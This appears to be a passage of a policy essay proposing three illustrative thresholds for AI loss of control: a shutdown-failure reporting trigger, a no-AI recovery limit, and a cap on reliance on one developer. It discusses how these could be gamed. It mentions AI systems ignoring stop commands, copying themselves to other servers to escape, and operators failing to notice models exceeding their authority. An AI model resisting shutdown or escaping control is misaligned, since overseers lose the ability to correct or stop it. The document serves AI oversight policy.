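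No company appears to have replied to the paper directly, but Anthropic has taken steps in the same direction. Its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, instructs the model never to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the company also refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to uphold the same limits.

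These rules work best against people who are trying to take power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a power seizure could also be unintentional, if governments come to depend on highly advanced AI for critical operations and AI companies gradually replace democratic institutions as the place where society makes decisions. A model that refuses to help with coups wouldn't prevent this.

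### Three illustrative thresholds

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that it was still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. The three examples below illustrate forms that a threshold for loss of control could take. Their numbers are placeholders that someone would have to justify.

1. Reporting trigger: operators must tell a regulator within three days if they could not modify or stop an AI system for more than four hours, whether or not anyone came to harm.
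2. Recovery limit: every critical public service must be able to run at an agreed minimum level within seven days of losing all its AI systems.
3. Concentration limit: one developer's models may handle no more than 40 percent of the work in any essential government function.

| | Reporting trigger | Recovery limit | Concentration limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure it? | Yes, from logs | Yes, by switching systems off | Only roughly |
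| Is it early enough? | Usually, but not if a model spreads within minutes | Yes, possibly by years | Yes |
| Is it clear who is responsible? | Yes, the operator | Yes, whoever runs the service | Yes, the government as buyer |
| Is it hard to game? | Fairly, with regular drills | Only if a regulator sets the terms | No |
| Does it catch the test case? | No | Yes, if officials can no longer do the work | Only if one developer dominates |

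### The reporting trigger

This trigger turns the EU Code's definition of loss of control into an event with a measurable duration. Logs would record when operators first tried to stop a system and when it last acted. Unlike most existing incident triggers, it doesn't require an injury, a large loss or a deception.

The trigger's main weakness is that the clock starts only when somebody tries to stop the system. As far as public accounts show, operators in the 2026 incidents mostly failed to notice or understand what their models were doing, and didn't spend hours trying to stop them. The trigger would therefore probably have missed those incidents. Starting the clock when a system first exceeds its authority would catch more of them, but investigators would often have to work out afterwards when that happened.

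Operators could also avoid a report by never trying to stop a system they have doubts about, though regular shutdown drills would help with this. They could also stop one copy while others keep running, unless "stop" is defined to include all copies, as in the first IDAIS statement. Four hours is far too long for a model that can copy itself to other servers in minutes, so regulators would need a separate trigger for escape, such as the one in the EU Code.

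The hypothetical country never meets this trigger, because its operators can stop any system at once.

### The recovery limit

British financial regulators already have a similar rule. Banks, insurers and payment firms must identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the most disruption the service could suffer without causing intolerable harm to customers or the financial system. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios. They plan as if the disruption has already happened, so they don't have to estimate how likely it is. A recovery limit for AI would likewise avoid the need to estimate how likely a loss of control is.

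The seven days above would suit very few services, so regulators would have to set a limit for each one. A week without policing would be a disaster, but a week's delay to a budget would hardly matter. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expects firms to be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due.

An impact tolerance also doesn't restrict how a firm restores its service. A bank could replace a failed AI system with another developer's in two hours and meet its tolerance, even if nobody at the bank could do the system's work. The recovery limit is stricter because it requires the service to run without AI.

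This limit could give years of warning. Suppose a finance ministry at first needs one day to resume work by hand, and that time doubles every three years as experienced staff leave. It passes seven days in the ninth year, more than six years before the end of the hypothetical country's fifteen-year loss of control. By the end of the fifteenth year, the ministry needs 32 days.

A ministry could game the test by agreeing to a very low minimum level of service, scheduling the test in a quiet week, or hiring retired officials for it. An outside regulator would therefore have to set the level and choose the date. The tests also cost money and could do harm, for instance if doctors working without AI miss more tumours. Hospitals might have to test only a small share of their cases, which would show less about whether the whole service could cope without AI.

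Of the three thresholds, this one fits the hypothetical country best. The country would fail it because nobody in its finance ministry could draw up a budget by hand. But a country whose officials practised doing so every year could pass, even if no election could ever make them take over the work.

### The concentration limit

International banking rules include a comparable limit. A large bank's exposure to a single borrower generally can't exceed 25 percent of the bank's core capital, so that one borrower's default doesn't cause the bank to fail. Banks can measure exposure in money, but government work has no natural unit. A tax office could count cases, but a finance ministry produces one budget a year, and a model that drafts only the economic forecast may determine most of that budget.

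The limit is also easy to evade. Suppose a ministry divides its work equally among three contractors, and two of them build their products on the same developer's model. Each contractor has only a third of the work, but that developer's model handles two thirds. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the underlying models, and contractors would have to disclose which ones they use.

Even an accurate figure for concentration would need interpretation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, because someone still has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why correction fails, and that spreading AI more widely isn't necessarily safe either. A ministry that relies on one developer's AI for 60 percent of its work but could switch to another within a week may be safer than one that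 relies on a developer it can't replace for 30 percent.

If the hypothetical country buys its systems in equal shares from three developers, it stays within the concentration limit, but its voters still can't change anything. That limit addresses the danger that one company or its leaders could coerce a government. A society that hands its decisions to many different systems needs another kind of limit.

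### Are capability thresholds enough?

Koessler and colleagues consider capability thresholds easier to apply than limits on risk, and a company can test a model before release, while it can still withhold the model. These are good reasons to rely mostly on capability thresholds for model-level loss of control, with an incident trigger as a backup.

It works less well for a society, because testing a model can't show how much a country will come to depend on it. Preventing the test case with capability thresholds alone would require companies to withhold any model that can run a budget office, and everyone would lose the benefits. A recovery limit would let a government use the model as long as the government could still manage without it. So a threshold for lost control could sometimes be less restrictive than a capability threshold.

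Stix and colleagues also look beyond capabilities, because researchers still have a poor understanding of how capabilities contribute to loss of control. They recommend limiting where a system is deployed, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. Organisations can apply these limits today. Several small permissions that seem harmless separately can add up to the kind of dependence the recovery limit would detect.

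### Should companies judge political legitimacy?

A company that decides which governments deserve its help has a great deal of unelected power. The US government has made a version of this argument in court. After the contract dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

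The three illustrative thresholds avoid most of this problem because they use hours, days and shares of work, which can be measured the same way under any government. An operator can report that it couldn't stop a system without judging whether a minister should be in office.

Rules against coups require judgement. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether that power remains accountable, and whether they are acting openly. Reasonable people will disagree about some cases. But building a model to obey any official is also a political choice, because the model would help a president who had lost an election stay in office. Companies could reasonably have their models refuse in flagrant cases like that and leave disputed ones to courts and legislatures.

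### Does slow harm belong to governments?

No single developer is to blame for what happens to the hypothetical country, so the recovery and concentration limits apply to whoever runs or buys the service. A developer would be subject to the reporting trigger only when it operates the system.

But governments need developers' help. The developer may be the only one who knows that three contractors use the same model. It can also make its systems easier or harder to leave, for instance by choosing whether customers can export their records and instructions in a usable form. Raman and colleagues similarly expect that managing cumulative risks will need commitments from everyone involved in AI.

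Leaving the problem to governments also creates a conflict of interest. A finance ministry that saves money by replacing its staff with AI has little reason to publish a failed recovery test. An independent audit office that reports to parliament would be a better judge, as long as it doesn't rely on the same AI systems for its audits.

### Would false alarms discredit the rest?

Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear definition people will "cry wolf" about events that fall short of loss of control, making the real threat seem speculative. A trigger with no minimum duration would invite such false alarms. Suppose companies run a million AI agents. Each year, one in 1,000 ignores a stop command for at least a minute, usually because of a software fault, and one in 100,000 ignores it for more than four hours. Without a minimum, the regulator would get about 1,000 reports a year. With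 a four-hour minimum it would get 10, few enough to investigate each one.

A high minimum would also exclude the 990 shorter failures, some of which may be early signs of a serious problem. Regulators could collect reports of these confidentially and publish only totals. American aviation does something similar through a NASA programme, which receives tens of thousands of confidential safety reports a year without leading passengers to dismiss the risk of crashes.

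The danger of false alarms differs between the three thresholds. A failed recovery test is embarrassing, but it correctly shows that the service can't run without AI. The concentration limit would cause the most trouble, because a government could exceed it for years without visible harm, and officials might learn to ignore the warning.
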